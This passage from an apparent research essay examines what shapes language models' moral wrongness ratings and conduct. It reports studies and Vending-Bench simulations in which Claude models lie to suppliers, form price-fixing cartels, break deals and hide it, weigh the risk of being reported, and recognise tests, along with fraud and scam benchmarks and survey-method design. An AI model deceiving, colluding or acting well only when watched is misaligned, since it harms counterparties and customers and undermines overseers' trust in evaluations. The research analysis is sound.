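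Each judge gave its verdict on a prompt twice, once with no help and once with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term, and the researchers recorded how often the verdict changed. They estimated how familiar a prompt was from the frequency of its rarest word, excluding the 200 most common words, in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text in the prompt's language.

The rarer that word was, the more often the judges changed their verdicts. They did so about twice as often on the English prompts as on the multilingual ones, where they kept more than 70% of their verdicts. About 25% of the words in the English set were missing from the web sample, compared with 3% in the multilingual set. On average, the explanations also made the judges more accurate on the English prompts, but they gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual ones.

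Word frequency did not reliably predict whether explaining a term would change the verdict. In one prompt, "LeBron" was a euphemism for masturbation, and explaining this changed 38% of verdicts even though the name is common. In another, "learn Chinese" was an insult aimed at struggling athletes, and explaining it changed no verdicts. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that a word's frequency in one web sample is only a rough proxy for what a particular judge knows.

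This result supports the view that models' verdicts are less firm on things that rarely appear in their training text. It doesn't show that models judge those things more leniently or more harshly, because the researchers related frequency to how often verdicts changed, not to the direction of the changes. The result is also compatible with the moral-considerations view, because the meaning of a slang word is a morally relevant fact, and a judge who learns it should reconsider.

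Another of their experiments shows how much the answer words can matter. The researchers gave the judges altered safety policies that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same altered rules, the judges changed more than twice as many answers. They evidently associated something with the word "unsafe" that the written definition did not override. Alloula and colleagues think safety training is largely responsible. If so, the association has more to do with post-training than with how often acts are discussed.

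### Is evaluating an act like recalling a fact?

The main objection to using this evidence is that recalling a fact and evaluating an act are different tasks. A model can't work out from general principles where Dante was born, so it has to guess if it hasn't read the answer. But if a question describes what the hearing-aid fitter does to his customers, a model can work out that his conduct is wrong even if it has never read about such a case.

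A defender can reply that multiplication can also be worked out, yet GPT-J still did far worse with less common numbers. I think this reply only partly succeeds, because GPT-J was bad at multiplication, and the effect of frequency nearly vanished in the one task whose rule it seemed to have mastered. So perhaps frequency matters where a model has only partly learned a rule. Results on arithmetic can't settle whether current models have fully learned the considerations behind moral judgments, which is the question in dispute.

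There is another problem with the analogy. In the arithmetic and trivia studies, frequency made answers more accurate. It didn't make them larger, and GPT-J did not give bigger products for more common numbers. The closest equivalent for ratings would be that models come nearer to the human norm for acts that people discuss a lot:

|model's rating − human norm| gets smaller as discussion frequency rises

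This would support the idea that models represent rare acts poorly. It wouldn't show that frequent condemnation raises an act's wrongness rating, or that frequent casual mention lowers it.

Biderman and colleagues found some evidence that word counts can change the direction of a model's answers as well as their accuracy. They retrained several of their models on the last 7% of the training text after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The models then showed less gender stereotyping about occupations, and the largest one tested went from favoring the stereotypes to favoring the opposite. The edit changed only pronouns and added no arguments against stereotypes. Still, linking a pronoun to an occupation is much closer to simple word association than judging a cartel is.

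### The nearest evidence on moral judgments

There appears to be no published study that directly correlates models' wrongness ratings with discussion frequency. Several come near it.

Christian and colleagues found that their reward models overvalued more frequent words. This finding is the closest match to the view because a reward score is an evaluation, but it concerns how common the answer is, not how common the act someone asks about is. The preference for common words is also not overwhelming, since one of the models scored "felicity" slightly above "love".

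*Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) reports counts of moral words in the text used to fine-tune the model Zephyr. "Care" and "caring" were the most common, and the paper takes this to explain why models such as Falcon use the word "care" so much. This explanation is speculative because Falcon is a different model. It also concerns the words models use to justify themselves, not their ratings.

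In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined how three open models represent six kinds of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The models did not group them as a leading psychological theory predicts, and he concludes that the arrangement reflects corpus statistics. This inference is indirect, because a failure to match one theory doesn't show what the arrangement does match. The six representations also shared something that six non-moral concepts lacked. Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might be emotional charge rather than morality, which would fit the tone explanation.

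The best evidence against a simple wording effect comes from Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences about very good and very bad acts and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors, such as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". In the three models they examined most closely, moral ratings correlated at .91 to .98 with people's moral ratings and at only .02 to .05 with people's grammar ratings. So clumsy and very rare wording barely affected the moral ratings. But the acts were still easy to recognize, and we can't learn from this study what happens when the act itself is rare.

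Moral content did influence grammar ratings in several open models, which rated correct sentences as less grammatical if they described something wrong. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. The models seem to have had a general representation of good and bad that affected their grammar ratings.

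Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for such a general sense in 14 open models. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, others etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, and others no judgment of conduct. The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads, components that carry information between words, from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. The heads that affected moral verdicts affected the other judgments of conduct about as much.

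They also examined internal features that seemed at first to detect moral content, and found that most responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt. Surface wording had caused more errors in the researchers' tools than in the models, which could usually identify whether a phrase concerned morality, manners or something else. One would expect a shared sense of good and bad if names take on the tone of the text around them. But one would also expect it if moral judgment is one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct, which some psychologists believe is true of people.

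## The view that training rewards and the risk of being caught set the boundary

Alloula and colleagues suspected that safety training had given their judge models a fixed interpretation of the word "unsafe". Post-training might similarly shape judgments of wrongdoing, and a model might treat fraud, lying and price fixing differently only because its training did.

But training can only penalize what a grader notices, whether the grader is a person or another program. Suppose an act helps a model finish its task, which earns it some reward, and a grader who notices the act takes points away. On average, the act then changes the model's reward by

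gain − (chance that a grader notices × penalty)

In an example with invented numbers, a model gains 2 points for bluffing to a supplier and loses 10 if a grader notices, which happens 10% of the time. The average effect is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1, so training encourages bluffing. The model gains 5 points for making a false insurance claim and also loses 10 if a grader notices, but this happens 90% of the time. The average effect is 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, so training discourages false claims. The victim's loss doesn't affect these averages unless developers set higher penalties for more harmful acts.

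Such training could affect a model in two ways. The model might learn habits, such as bluffing and avoiding insurance fraud, without considering who is watching. Or it might learn to judge, as it works, whether anyone would notice. A warning that someone will check the results should make a model behave better if it estimates the risk of being caught, but should make little difference if it only has habits.

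A grader sees all of a model's rating but may miss some of its conduct. If graders prefer stern answers, training could produce a model that condemns price fixing when asked about it but still fixes prices when it has the opportunity.

### Claude Fable 5 in the vending business

Much of the interest in this view comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* introduces a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers and orders stock by email. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

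In June 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competing distributor. It had also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the first five arena runs the lab reported, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

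The lab also ran its own internal business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to form cartels (by Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but even allowing for that, it sent emails about coordinating prices at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. The scheming wasn't very profitable, and Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the arena.

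Yet Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Some of the acts it refused on ethical grounds seemed more benign to the lab than the ones it committed. The lab speculates that Fable 5's boundaries depend on how detectable an act is rather than how much real-world harm it would do. Quiet price coordination and mild deception are harder to flag than outright fraud. The lab also cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

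That caution is sensible because Andon Labs does not appear to have asked the models to rate any of these acts. The lab itself judged the refused acts to be milder, and the public may see insurance fraud and price fixing differently. The lab also didn't measure how easily a grader would detect each act.

Fable 5's reasoning is also oddly frank for a model trying to avoid detection. It wrote that one of its plans was "technically collusion" and then went ahead with it. If the risk of detection matters here, it may have influenced the model through habits from training, or the relevant risk may have been detection by the other characters in the simulation, not by whoever reads its reasoning.

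Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published about two weeks earlier, gives better evidence of a model weighing the risk. The simulation includes a tool for reporting other agents' unfair behavior. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether it could "get reported for" the collusion. It concluded that the rules didn't forbid it, joined, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. Another time, it stayed out of a cartel because the plan was risky and probably against the rules. The lab had the impression that Opus 4.8 declined unethical acts out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. But these are the models' own explanations, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that a model's stated reasons don't always match its choices.

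### Other explanations of the refusal

Fable 5 may simply do what people in business commonly do. Buyers often invent a better offer, and many texts describe this. Its refusal of insurance fraud is harder to explain this way, since people often pad insurance claims too. For this explanation to hold, price fixing would have to be more common than insurance fraud, or people would at least have to write about it as more acceptable, and it isn't obvious that either is true.

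There is also some evidence that models' choices do not follow what they expect people to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, someone witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault, at one of four levels of severity, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked the models in separate questions whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would report it.

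There were 1,296 prompts. When asked what was right, every model favored reporting at a median rate above 90%. The models predicted that people would report far less often, especially when the culprit was someone close. Their own decisions were nearer to what they had called right than to what they expected of people. If a model had copied its picture of human behavior, its decisions would have been nearer to its predictions. But these are only stated decisions. Answering yes to "Do you report it?" has no consequences for a model, whereas refusing to join a cartel may cost it money in the simulation.

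Another explanation is that bluffing is a normal part of negotiation. This accounts for both the lies to suppliers and the refusal to commit fraud, because an insurer doesn't expect bluffing in a claim. It doesn't account for the cartels, because the customers who pay the higher prices aren't negotiating, and Fable 5 itself called price fixing illegal.

Some lies in the simulation also went well beyond a vague bluff. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one by a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. The model then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. This comes close to fraud, since the supplier apparently relied on the false figure and earned less as a result, though a court might disagree. Models may be avoiding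 acts called fraud while committing similar acts called negotiation. That would fit the view that ratings follow wording at least as well as it fits the view that they follow detectability.

A third possible explanation for Fable 5's bad behavior is that it had identified its setting as a simulation, but this by itself gives it no reason to treat fraud differently. Fable 5 wrote at one point that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and a false insurance claim in a simulation hurts nobody either.

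The explanation works better if the model distinguishes between a game and a test. An invitation to commit insurance fraud looks like something a safety researcher would write, and a model that recognized it as a test might refuse for that reason. Later Claude models can recognize this benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, relays Andon Labs' account that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2, remembered details of the paper about it, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. If Fable 5 refused fraud because it suspected a test, the simulation reading is hard to distinguish from the detectability reading, since in both the model behaves well where it expects somebody to check.

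The cases are also consistent with moral considerations. A model that gave most weight to deceit and to large losses to a single victim could refuse fraud and still join cartels. But this account would fit the lies to suppliers only by assuming that bluffs are expected, which is the explanation the negotiation reading uses.

### Later models break the pattern

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, behaved more like Fable 5 than like Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. It also proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, compared with twice for GPT-5.6 Sol and once for Kimi K3. It dropped a deal with Kimi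 K3 and didn't disclose this for a week.

Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings can be correct because the tests differ, so it is risky to judge a model's honesty by its conduct in any one environment.

In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in six solo runs each and four arena games between them. All three deceived suppliers, but none colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Because models often misremember prices, the lab counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure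 was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made up the number on purpose.

| Model | Lies to suppliers | Price fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | None seen | Never accepted an invitation |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None seen | Joined cartels |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Proposed cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
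| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Rejected it about thirty times |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | None seen |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | None seen |

In this table, Opus 4.8 fixed prices without lying, and Opus 5.5 lied without fixing prices. This conflicts with the simplest version of the detectability reading, in which every model avoids acts that are too easy to detect and models differ only in how much risk they accept. On that reading, a model that committed the riskier act would also commit the safer one, if both were profitable. But whichever act is riskier, one of these two models committed it and not the safer one. The same argument counts against the idea that all the models avoid acts above some level on a shared scale of harm.

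A defender of this view can reply that the graders changed. If Anthropic had got better at catching collusion by the time it trained Opus 5.5, the model would have learned to avoid collusion while continuing to lie. This is possible, but it's a guess about unpublished training details. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 does suggest that post-training matters, since human writing about price fixing probably changed little in two months. But developers can change the pretraining data too, so comparing the same model before and after post-training would give better evidence.

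Rewarding a model for profit does not always teach it to lie. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance of any model, $15,515, and the lab never saw it lie.

### Models that do commit fraud

The refusal in the Fable 5 case may not be typical. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios that were based on US court cases and checked by legal experts. Each scenario gave the model a chance to mislead someone about a material fact but did not instruct it to. In one, the model could describe product testing as "independent" even though the company had paid for it. In others, it could hide a regulatory investigation from clients.

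Every scenario came in three forms. The model either advised a user, drafted a message for the user to send, or acted for the user directly. With no added pressure, the fraud rates were:

| Task | Responses that involved fraud |
| --- | --- |
| Advising | 3.0% |
| Drafting | 14.7% |
| Acting | 21.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to over 40%. Kolt also collected a human baseline from 996 people. Models concealed facts more often than they misrepresented them. The detectability reading predicts this, because a grader has no false sentence to find when a model leaves a fact out. But many people think keeping quiet is less wrong than lying, and a model that had learned this attitude would show the same pattern.

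Those scenarios offer a temptation in the middle of ordinary work. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instead told ten models to play the seller in a common online scam, in which a "free" item requires an advance payment for delivery. Another copy of the same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 conversations, and eight of the ten models went along with the scam in almost every conversation. The most willing sellers invented names and phone numbers to reassure cautious buyers. In 133 conversations, the seller recognized the scam but still took the money.

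It's hard to think of a fraud that is easier to recognize than this one, so anyone who thinks models avoid fraud because it is blatant has to explain why these models didn't. The instructions are probably part of the reason, since a model may treat a role in a system prompt as permission or as fiction. Rivasseau (2026) similarly found in *I must delete the evidence* that most of 16 models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profit in his scenario. So the Fable 5 result is better described as one model refusing insurance fraud in one environment than as evidence that models generally refuse to commit fraud.

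### Does the risk of a check change what models do?

A more direct way to test whether the risk of being caught sets the boundary is to change that risk and keep the rest of the task the same. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something like this with seven open-weight models. The models filled in records from given facts in scenarios that included a tax return, a medical claim and a disclosure of water damage. A record counted as misreported if it contradicted the facts, made something up, left out a required disclosure or followed a reporting rule that made it false.

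In some runs, the prompt mentioned that somebody might check the record. With this warning, misreporting fell in 7 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 23. This is weak evidence that models estimate the risk of being caught as they work. However, misreporting was already rare in that part of the study, so a warning could not reduce it much. In a part where misreporting was more common, telling the models that they were being evaluated reduced the average rate from 32.4% to 25.4%, but nearly all of the decreases varied between repetitions.

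An excuse had a much clearer effect. When Qi and colleagues replaced the correct filing rule with an internal rule that led to a false record, average misreporting rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. In the scenario about album sales, the new rule required the model to give journalists the number of copies distributed, 50,000, instead of actual sales. Some of the increase may be plain obedience, but it also fits Andon Labs' broader suggestion that models misbehave if training rewards it and then find ways to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Fable 5 could describe a cartel as "market stabilization" and a lie to a supplier as bargaining, but there is no similarly respectable term for a false insurance claim. The availability of an excuse might therefore explain the June pattern as well as detectability does. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other on these acts.

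Other evidence gives some support to the idea that the risk of being caught matters. *DecepEval* (2026) reports that nine leading models, when given incentives to deceive, deceived less in software tasks where a program could check the result than in medical, legal and financial tasks. But these types of work also differ in many other ways. For example, a programmer gains very little by lying about whether code runs, and a model's training in software probably rewarded code that works.

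### Why conduct says little about ratings

Fable 5 wrote in one arena run that fixing prices with competitors was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it pursued a price agreement with a competitor called Owen. Its later conduct alone would suggest that it saw nothing wrong with price fixing, but its earlier statement contradicts that. Similarly, a man who cheats on his taxes may sincerely say in a survey that tax evasion is very wrong.

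The remark isn't a wrongness rating either. A model could call both price fixing and insurance fraud unethical whether it would rate them 5 and 9 or give both a 9. The cartels and the refusal of insurance fraud therefore don't show that Fable 5 would rate price fixing as mild, or as less wrong than insurance fraud.

FraudBench supports the same point with far more cases. The fraud rate was about seven times as high when the model acted as when it advised, even though the facts of both versions of each scenario came from the same court case. Advising is closer to giving a judgment, so a model's judgments may be much stricter than its behavior. Kolt also found that telling models to maximize profits raised the fraud rate and telling them to obey the law lowered it. An instruction to maximize profits doesn't make deceiving a client any less wrong. Models sometimes recognized the legal risk and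 committed the fraud anyway, so ignorance of the law can't explain all of these cases.

Researchers can also misjudge what counts as misconduct. *Position* (2026) describes an audit of DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing deception. In 27 of them, at least one version left out information the model needed to recognize the deception. In one, a client asks for help showing the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation, but the prompt never mentions that the donation didn't happen, so a model that presents the certificate has no reason to think it is false. Anthropic also cautions that, in its own audits, the frequency of a failure is only a rough guide when researchers went looking for interesting failures, and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation.

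Price fixing is especially hard to classify. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* mentions a case in which Fable 5 told a competitor that it would not agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a rival's price without an agreement is legal, so Fable 5 may have found a lawful way to get much of what a cartel would have given it, although one might still call the plan a disguised cartel.

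## Obtaining comparable ratings from models and from people

A researcher can infer little about a model's wrongness ratings from its conduct, so to learn how it rates price fixing, she has to ask it. To compare its answer with a human norm, she has to ask people the same question. This is hard because respondents interpret a question like "How bad is fraud?" in different ways.

### Which judgment does the question collect?

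Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews the psychological research and divides moral judgments into four classes:

| Class | What people judge | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Anything at all, including accidents, as good or bad | How bad is it that the buyer lost her savings? |
| Norm judgment | An intentional act, usually before anyone has done it, as permitted, required or forbidden | Is it permissible to hide a defect from a buyer? |
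| Wrongness judgment | An intentional act that someone has done, considering why they did it | How morally wrong was it to hide the defect? |
| Blame judgment | A person, for an act or for an unintended result | How much blame does the seller deserve? |

Someone asked "How bad is fraud?" might give an evaluation, as the wording suggests, or might instead consider how strictly society forbids fraud, how wrong it is to deceive people for money, or how much blame a particular swindler deserves. They might also answer a legal question, such as how long fraudsters go to prison. These answers can differ. Suppose two sellers each hide a similarly cracked foundation and only one of the houses collapses. In the studies Malle reviews, outcomes affected blame more than they affected judgments of wrongness, so we would expect people to blame the seller of the collapsed house more but rate the two acts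 as about equally wrong.

Some experiments support the distinctions. In one that Malle describes, people judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected their ratings of how bad the theft was but not how morally wrong it was. In another, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of several. If "morally wrong" just meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called diverting the train morally wrong, but 49% did.

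Other studies found almost no difference between ratings of how wrong, blameworthy or impermissible an act was. Malle suspects that their design hid the difference, because participants judged only acts that people had already done, and always on rating scales. The choice of word may therefore matter little in a survey about fraud. Researchers can easily check this by using different words with separate groups of people and separate runs of the model.

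People also reinterpret questions that don't fit the case. In one study, participants rated events, including accidents, on a scale from "permissible" to "forbidden". It makes no sense to forbid an accident, so Malle thinks some participants instead rated how much blame the person deserved. A question about blame for price fixing has a similar problem, because it doesn't specify whether to blame the companies or the managers who made the deal. Asking "How morally wrong is it to...", followed by an intentional act, avoids most of these problems.

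### Public surveys that cover these acts

The largest relevant survey is almost fifty years old. In 1977, 60,000 American adults took part in the National Survey of Crime Severity, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985. Interviewers told them that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion, so that a crime twice as serious would get 20. Each person rated 25 crimes out of a total of 204. The researchers then put all the ratings on a common scale, on which a score of 20 still means twice as serious as a score of 10. Here are some of the results:

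| Offense | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A doctor cheats on claims to a federal health insurance plan | 14.1 |
| A person pays a witness to give false testimony | 12.2 |
| A person knowingly lies under oath during a trial | 11.4 |
| Several large companies illegally fix retail prices | 9.2 |
| A person illegally gets monthly welfare checks of $200 | 8.3 |
| An employee embezzles $1,000 | 6.2 |
| A person cheats on a federal income tax return | 4.5 |
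| A store owner knowingly sells "large" eggs as "extra-large" | 1.9 |

By these scores, the doctor's fraud was about 1.5 times as serious as price fixing, and lying under oath was about 1.2 times as serious. Small differences between scores may mean nothing. For example, a bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, lower than the 33.0 for a bomb that injured one person. The Bureau suggests that such oddities arose because no one rated all 204 crimes.

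More recent surveys cover price fixing. Stephan's *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price-Fixing and Cartel Enforcement in Britain* (2007) found that only about 6 in 10 people considered it dishonest and 1 in 10 would imprison the individuals responsible. He ran follow-up surveys in Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States in 2014, according to his archived dataset, *Public attitudes to price fixing and cartel enforcement* (2016). His *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price Fixing* (2015) reports that people in the four countries understood that price fixing is harmful and supported punishing it. According to his university, the University of East Anglia (2015), respondents on balance saw price fixing as less serious than the other practices in the survey, but a significant proportion considered it as serious as fraud.

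The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's *Who Me?* reports a survey of more than 1,500 American insurance buyers in February and March 2023. The Coalition is an alliance of insurers, consumer groups and government agencies. When asked "Do you consider insurance fraud a crime?", 84% of respondents said yes. The figure was between 87% and 96% among people over 45, depending on age, and about 64% among the youngest.

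This question is about illegality, so the Coalition goes too far when it describes the other 16% as unwilling to accept that stealing from insurers is "wrong or criminal". Someone can think that padding a claim is wrong but not a crime. The answer options also confused wrongness with illegality. Almost 9% of respondents chose an answer saying that insurance companies rip people off, "so it's fair", which is a moral excuse in reply to a legal question.

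The press release about the survey, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Is insurance fraud a crime?* (2023), makes a similar inference. It says that more than 36% of Americans believe it is acceptable to submit an inflated car damage claim. But the survey had asked whether people would add old damage to a claim, which measures temptation at least as much as moral judgment. About 35% said they had done so, definitely would, or might, and the 36% figure comes from the same question about storm damage to a house.

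Simpson, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of White-Collar Crime Seriousness*, avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same point of comparison. In May and June 2015, they asked 2,050 Americans whether each of ten white-collar crimes, including overbilling for insurance, was more or less serious than a burglary of $10,000 worth of jewelry. They set every stated loss or gain at $10,000 so that people wouldn't just rate the sums. Unfortunately, the list didn't include price fixing.

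### Would the public agree with Andon Labs?

Andon Labs thought some of the acts Claude Fable 5 refused were more benign than some it committed. If that applies to insurance fraud, insurance fraud is no worse than fixing prices or lying to suppliers. The public, however, seems to consider insurance fraud worse than price fixing. The doctor's insurance fraud scored well above price fixing in 1977, and Stephan's respondents on balance put price fixing below other financial offenses.

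But a doctor who cheats a federal program abuses a position of trust and takes taxpayers' money. A false claim by a vending business against a private insurer might have scored much lower. Simpson and colleagues found that people were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate a crime as worse than the burglary if the victim was an organization, and about 8 points more likely if an organization committed it. Both effects support the lab's opinion, because the victim of insurance fraud is usually a company, and companies commit price fixing.

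The surveys don't ask about anything close to lying to suppliers. Lying under oath is much more serious than inventing a rival's quote, and the mislabeled eggs deceive customers, not a business in a negotiation. So the surveys are modest evidence against the lab's opinion about price fixing, but they don't settle whether the rest of its opinion is right.

They also measured seriousness, which isn't quite the same as wrongness. Simpson and colleagues note that researchers generally agree that seriousness includes both how wrong an act is and how much harm it does. A crime can therefore score highly because it causes a large financial loss. A researcher who wants to compare a model's ratings with people's will probably have to collect the human ratings herself, using the same wording that the model gets.

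### Scales, pairs and probabilities

The most direct way to get a rating from a model is to ask for a number on a scale, repeating the question many times because the answer can vary between runs. Asking for a number is also the easiest method to use with people. Its main weakness is that the numbers have no fixed meaning, so two raters who consider an act equally wrong may give it a 7 and a 9.

In a paired comparison, the model chooses which of two acts is more wrong. Repeated choices can also show how far apart the acts are, if we assume that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a model picks insurance fraud over price fixing 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and price fixing over a white lie 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1). If the assumption holds, it will pick insurance fraud over the white lie with odds of 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, or about 98.7% of the time, which a researcher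 can test. If the model always makes the same choice, though, the comparisons show only the order of the acts. Paired comparisons also don't show whether the model rates either act as wrong at all.

A researcher with access to a model's answer probabilities can compute its average rating without repeating the question, as in the earlier example of the base model that rated price fixing at 7.1. The probabilities also show whether the model's answers are split between different ratings. If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.55 and 3 a probability of 0.45, always choosing the most probable number would produce 8 every time and hide the split.

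Reading a rating from the model's probabilities can go wrong in several ways. Some models write "10" in two pieces, starting with "1", so the probability of "1" includes the cases in which the model was about to write "10". A scale from 1 to 7 avoids this. The model may also begin with a sentence instead of a number. Companies often don't release the probabilities, and then the researcher has to go back to asking the question repeatedly.

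### Averaging over question forms

Repeating a question doesn't help if its wording or layout pushes the model toward one answer every time. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for handling this problem, along with MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

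The researchers gave the survey to 28 models and put every scenario to them in three styles. In the A/B style, the model answers with a letter. In the Repeat style, it copies out the action it would take. In the Compare style, it says yes or no to whether it would prefer one action over the other. Each style comes in two versions with the actions in opposite orders, which makes six question forms. The models answered each form 5 or 10 times, and a set of rules matched every answer to one of the actions. The final figure for an action is the average over the forms:

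P(action) = (1/6) × Σ P(action | form)

Here is an invented example, in which a shopkeeper can refuse or accept a competitor's offer to fix prices. The numbers are the shares of answers in which a model refuses:

| Style | Refusal listed first | Refusal listed second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/B | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Repeat | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Compare | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average is 4.8/6 = 0.80. Using only the A/B style would have given a refusal rate of 100% with the refusal listed first and 60% with it listed second.

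An average of 50% can arise in two very different ways. One model might be undecided and give each answer half the time in every form. Another might always choose whichever action comes first. Scherrer and colleagues separate these cases by means of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

For two actions, H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice, 1 if it splits evenly and about 0.72 if it splits 80 to 20. They compute it for each form and take the average, which measures how undecided the model is once the wording is fixed. They also compute how much the forms disagree with one another. The two quantities add up to the entropy of the overall average:

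total uncertainty = average uncertainty within forms + disagreement between forms

The undecided model and the model that always picks the first action both have a total of 1, but the first model's total is all indecision and the second's comes entirely from the question forms. In the shopkeeper example, the total is 0.72, of which about 0.60 is indecision and 0.12 comes from the question forms.

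When one action was clearly better, most models usually chose it. Three small OpenAI models were exceptions. They gave confident answers that changed with the question style and the order of the actions, so their apparent uncertainty came mostly from how the questions were asked. Some small models from Google and BigScience were also uncertain, but they stayed uncertain however the questions were asked.

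All of those models are now old, and order probably matters less for the best current ones. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, ranging from whether the comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one fell by nearly half. Those four models also scored lowest of the nine on a general index of capability. Rating hate speech differs from rating acts such as fraud, but a researcher who asks about several acts in one prompt should expect a similar effect and vary the order of the acts.

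MoralChoice has to be changed to produce wrongness ratings, because its questions are about what the model would do or prefer, and Malle reports that in people such decisions follow different patterns from moral judgments. The model should instead be asked how morally wrong the act is, and the question forms should include scales that run in both directions. If a model gives fraud a 9 when 10 means "extremely wrong" and a 3 when 10 means "not wrong at all", the second answer becomes 10 − 3 = 7, and the average is 8. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the forms share.

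### Refusals and crowded scales

Some models refused to answer a few of the MoralChoice scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues added an instruction not to reply with statements like "I am a language model and cannot answer moral questions", which was usually enough. They left out any remaining invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they counted its response to that form as split evenly between the actions.

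Replacing refusals with the middle of the scale can reverse the order of two acts. Suppose a model always rates lying at 7, but rates fraud at 9 in 40% of runs and refuses to answer in the rest. If each refusal counts as a 5, the average for fraud is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, which is below lying. Leaving refusals out gives an average of 9, but this can also mislead, since a model may refuse because it treats the act as especially bad or because the question resembles a request for help with a crime. It is best to report refusals separately, along with the exact instruction used to reduce them.

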